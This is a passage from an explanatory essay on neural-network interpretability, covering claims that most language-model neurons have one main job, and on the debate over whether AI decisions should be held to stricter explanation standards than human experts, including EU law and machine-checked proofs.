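Carlson's skill turned out to depend largely on one clue that other people could describe. To explain a neural network in a similar way, people need to find parts of it that they can describe. The obvious candidates are its *neurons*, the simple units that make it up. For years, describing them looked hopeless because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

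In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such neurons. He had helped find some of the original examples. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He also describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

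Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as "one job". For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether these responses count as one job.

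In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) support part of this with a different method. They examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron's effect is easy to describe even though its triggers have little in common. It helps produce the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

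They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which fits Budding's suggestion that a fact may be spread over several layers. But most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them.

### Why naming the parts is not enough

Labels for neurons do not by themselves explain how a network does something. Someone who knew only that Claude had features for "ends in 6", "ends in 9" and "near 60" would not know how it reached 95. Researchers found the explanation by tracing how the features affected one another, and the experiment with the journal confirmed one of those steps. A list of neurons also leaves out attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another.

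The number of neurons is another difficulty. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that only a small share of neurons matters at any one moment. In the model they tested, the parts of each layer in use at a given moment had 4,096 neurons. Switching off all but the 320 most active in each layer increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But a model with 40 such layers would still have 12,800 neurons left on for each *token* (a word or part of a word).

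The pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), allowing the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has so many more in total. A neuron-by-neuron account of one output would therefore get longer as models grew, even if every neuron had one clear function.

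This may be why estimates of how well people understand networks differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neurons with one main job. Both could be roughly right, since someone can know the job of nearly every neuron and still have little idea how the neurons work together. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, but that was before the two November papers. They give the claim about individual neurons better support but do not explain how whole networks work.

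Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions by using them to predict when individual neurons would become active. An explanation of a whole skill would have to do more, such as let a reader predict the network's answers to new questions. To show that the explanation also taught readers the skill, researchers would need an experiment like the one with the chicks, in which people read the explanation and then try the task themselves.

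## Whether to demand explanations that human experts cannot give

People who want AI systems to explain their decisions often hear that human experts can't explain theirs either. Set out in steps, this *double-standard argument* runs as follows:

1. A demand for an explanation is fair only if good human judges could meet it.
2. Human experts often cannot say how they reach their judgments.
3. So it is unfair to demand that AI systems show how they reach theirs.

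*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018), a widely cited paper, argues against demanding explanations from AI that human experts cannot give. It responds to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Judges do not meet that standard. They can list the factors behind a sentence and say how much weight each one carried, but not how those weights came to mind. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

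Zerilli and colleagues draw a milder conclusion than step 3. They support a legal right to an explanation, and object only to demands to explain a system's inner workings. For example, they would be satisfied if a car insurer told a customer that driving at night no more than 10% of the time would have earned the cheapest rate. They would also accept stricter rules for AI than for people if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory.

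*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses a related argument about medicine that the philosopher Alex London made in 2019. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Lithium, for example, has steadied patients' moods for decades, and nobody is sure how. London thinks that where medical knowledge is this incomplete, choosing an explainable system over a more accurate one can harm patients, because the explainable system will miss more disease. This argument for putting accuracy first would hold even if doctors could explain themselves perfectly.

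Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that asking people to explain a decision forces them to make up a story. He was more cautious in the WNYC Studios interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, saying that a writer's story about choosing a word probably has "some element of truth".

Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) summarises for the British Psychological Society, think algorithms bother people partly because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. This mistaken belief may contribute to demands for explanation.

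### Three things people may want to know

Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan may want a *causal explanation* of what actually produced the refusal, a *justification* that gives reasons why the refusal was right or acceptable, or *evidence of reliability*, which shows how often the bank's method gets such cases right.

A causal explanation, a justification and a good record can each exist without the others. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. That reason explains the choice causally but doesn't justify the move. If the move happens to be the best one available, a stronger player could justify it with reasons the first player never considered. A good record doesn't justify a decision either. If the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge in a patient, nobody would accept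 the surgeon's record as a reason for leaving it there.

Step 2 of the double-standard argument is well supported for causal explanations, as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings showed, but much weaker for justifications. A judge who can't say what made a witness seem dishonest must still show that the evidence supports the verdict and that the law allows the sentence. People can therefore owe a justification even when they can't give a causal explanation, and the argument gives no reason to excuse users of an AI system from the same duty.

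Zerilli and colleagues can agree, since they want people and machines alike to give the kind of reasons people give each other. But Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that explainable AI can't supply such reasons. On one common view, to give someone's reasons is to show their decision in a good light from their own point of view. This makes sense only if they have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise, and Graff thinks opaque models do not meet this condition. A list of the inputs that raised or lowered a score gives causes, and Graff warns that users who mistake these for reasons may rely on the system too much.

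Zerilli and colleagues reply that we can explain that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without knowing anything about the state of her brain. They think that talk of beliefs and desires usefully summarises whatever is going on inside her, and that similar summaries can be useful for machines. Graff is probably right that such a summary doesn't show that a machine has reasons, but a list of causes can still help someone decide whether a decision was justified. If the list is accurate and shows that a bank's system marked an applicant down for living in a mostly Black neighbourhood, a loan officer can overrule the system without settling whether it has beliefs.

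### Whether the decision matters more than the decider

Robbins rejects the comparison between people and machines in step 1. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. In his view, a decision needs an explanation if it can do harm, whether a person or a machine makes it. Refusing a loan therefore needs an explanation, but a chess move doesn't.

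Zerilli and colleagues also think standards should depend on the stakes, but Robbins goes on to argue that no one should use machine learning for any decision that needs an explanation. Robbins reasons that an explanation is useful only to someone who can tell whether its considerations are acceptable, and that anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

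It is often easier to recognise a bad reason than to write a rule that always gives the right answer. A loan officer, for example, may know that debts are relevant and skin colour is not, without knowing exactly how to weigh debts against income, savings and years in a job.

Robbins's own example of an acceptable opaque system is a classifier that decides whether a mole looks cancerous. Doctors find it hard to say what cancerous moles look like, and a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary biopsy. But if the classifier wrongly clears a mole, the patient could die. A causal explanation can also help users test such a system. In Kambhampati's column, surgeons' ink affected the results of a melanoma detector, and someone who learned this would know to test it on unmarked skin.

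### Whether giving a reason binds the speaker

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) argues that even a mistaken explanation can shape a person's later decisions, whereas the output of current XAI methods cannot shape an AI system's decisions in this way. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. She may be wrong about what caused her decision, but having said it, she is under pressure to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way, and colleagues will criticise her if she doesn't. Her stated reason can then become a real cause of her later decisions, which makes them easier to predict.

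Peters cites experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked people to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. When they later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar study of political opinions, the shift in people's views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

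Explanation programs usually do not change the systems they describe. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The system relies on their ethnicity, but a separate program reports that it relies on their age, because the two are correlated in the records. The report does not make the system start using age, so the explanation stays wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it.

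A defender of the double-standard argument can make several replies. The recruiter's commitment may help later applicants, but it doesn't tell the first one why she turned them down. In the experiments with faces, people became consistent by sticking to a choice they had never made, so consistency doesn't guarantee a good decision. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons from the fact that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, but a rejected applicant rarely sees enough of a recruiter's other decisions to make that accusation. Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

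The contrast is also less sharp for language models. When a model writes out its reasons, they become part of its input and can affect what it writes next. They don't affect separate conversations that don't include them.

Peters's second argument is about where expert intuition comes from. A doctor may have learned a rule consciously, practised it until it became automatic, and then forgotten the reasons for it. The intuition is now opaque, but it began as a rule that other doctors had examined and approved. This is a good reason to trust some intuitions, but it applies less well to Polanyi's X-ray students, who learned largely from examples.

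### Institutions and unfamiliar mistakes

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replied to the double-standard argument in 2021 by appealing to public reason, the idea that public institutions owe citizens justifications that citizens can assess. An institution must justify its decisions whatever the official who made them was thinking. As Peters summarises the argument, legal norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds, but AI systems are not subject to those norms and checks in the same way.

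Zerilli and colleagues had already questioned how well these checks work. Rights of appeal are limited, and prejudicial news coverage affects judges and juries to a similar degree. Groups also accept poor reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

These are good reasons to doubt that institutions always justify their decisions properly, but not good reasons to release them from the duty to do so. A court that buys a risk-scoring program still has to justify the sentences it passes. Maclure's argument therefore supports demanding justification from the court, which might be able to provide it without explaining the program's weights.

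Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a different reason for treating AI more strictly. People can tolerate each other's opacity because human minds work in broadly similar ways and make familiar mistakes. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and can fail in ways no person would. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway.

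One possible answer is that testing makes a system's mistakes familiar, and that a fixed classifier can give the same output for the same picture every time, while a tired human may not. This answer works for the mistakes that testers find, but they can't test for a mistake they haven't thought of. Studying what a system responds to is one way to discover such mistakes in advance.

### Whether accuracy is enough

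London assumes that a more accurate system leads to better decisions. Buijsman replies that this depends on what people do with the system's answers. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without the system, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's.

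People can also rely on a system too much. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people decide when to trust a system, but admits that the usual XAI methods have made little difference in experiments. Until better methods exist, he recommends using opaque systems for tasks where people can explain the final decision without mentioning the system. For example, one hospital system suggests which tests would help show whether a patient has sepsis, and doctors then base the diagnosis on the results.

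### One scan and three people who ask why

Buijsman also describes a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and one AI system read it independently, and either could send the woman for further tests. The new arrangement found more cancers and saved work.

Suppose the radiologist and the classifier flag the same scan. The radiologist has noticed a small mass with spiky edges. The classifier has produced a high score and a heat map of the areas that most affected the score.

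The patient asks why she has to come back. The radiologist can tell her that there is a lump, that its shape is sometimes a sign of cancer, and that only a biopsy can show whether it is. This justifies the biopsy even if the radiologist can't say what first made them notice the lump. A heat map is unlikely to help her. Robbins similarly argues that a physician may be able to evaluate a heat map of a brain scan, but a patient probably can't.

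The hospital can also give her evidence of the classifier's reliability, but the figure she needs is the share of flagged women who have cancer. Suppose that 60 out of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and that the classifier flags 90% of the women who have it and 5% of those who don't. It will flag 54 women with cancer and 497 without, so only about 10% of the 551 women it flags have the disease. A 10% chance of cancer is enough to justify another test but not an operation.

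A *colleague* who asks why wants to check the judgment. She might ask whether the mass could be a scar from earlier surgery, and the radiologist can answer by comparing the scan with an older one. The classifier can't discuss the scar, and its heat map shows where it detected something but not what. But the colleague can digitally remove the mass, rerun the classifier and see how much the score falls, then do the same with a thousand small changes to the image. She can't do this with the radiologist, who would remember the scan and get tired. So she may well learn more about what caused the classifier's score than about what caused the radiologist's judgment.

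A *regulator* wants to know whether to let a radiologist or a classifier read scans at all. The classifier's maker can run it on many thousands of old scans with known diagnoses and report its errors by age, ethnic group and make of scanner. A radiologist's record is usually shorter and harder to break down this way. But the classifier's error rates may change after a software update or on a new scanner, and the regulator may need a causal explanation to know which changes are likely to matter.

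The radiologist's training is also evidence of broader competence. Someone who has passed medical exams and worked under supervision is likely to notice that a scan is blurred or belongs to the wrong patient, even if nobody has tested them on it, while a classifier that only scores scans for cancer may miss these problems.

Liability gives radiologists a reason to be careful, since they can lose their licence for negligence. Zerilli and colleagues reply that machines do not need this incentive because nothing tempts them to be careless. That is true of the classifier, but not of the company that sells it, which can save money by testing it less. Liability also lets an injured patient claim compensation. So someone has to be liable for the classifier's mistakes, even if the classifier itself is not.

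### What European law requires

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22, in which a mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

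The court held that the customer could demand an understandable account of how the credit assessor had actually used their personal data to reach the result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the assessor claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

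The ruling requires a causal explanation much like the insurer's remark about driving at night. It doesn't require an account of every weight in a network, the kind of demand that worried Zerilli and colleagues.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that others make about them with the help of AI. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, when the decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk,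 which could leave the right with few decisions to cover until those rules take effect.

The woman with the flagged scan might not benefit from either right. A radiologist also flagged her scan, so the decision was not fully automated, and the AI Act generally treats diagnostic software as a medical device, which falls outside Annex III. She would then have to rely on her doctors' ordinary duty to inform her.

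### Certainty without understanding

In mathematics, evidence of reliability can be almost perfect without any explanation that a person would find helpful. To make a *machine-checked proof*, a person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer program then checks every step, regardless of how the author thought of the proof. This check covers the particular result, whereas a classifier's track record shows only how often it is right. People still have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

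The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians doubted a proof that nobody could check by hand. Georges Gonthier's machine-checked version of 2005 answered that doubt. But someone who reads through all the cases may still not feel they know why four colours are enough.

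Certainty is only part of what mathematicians want from a proof. They also want to understand why the theorem is true.

When an AI system finds a proof, the proof itself already justifies the theorem. But a mathematician can follow every written step and still not see which ideas would help with another problem. A causal explanation of how the system found the proof wouldn't necessarily provide this understanding either.
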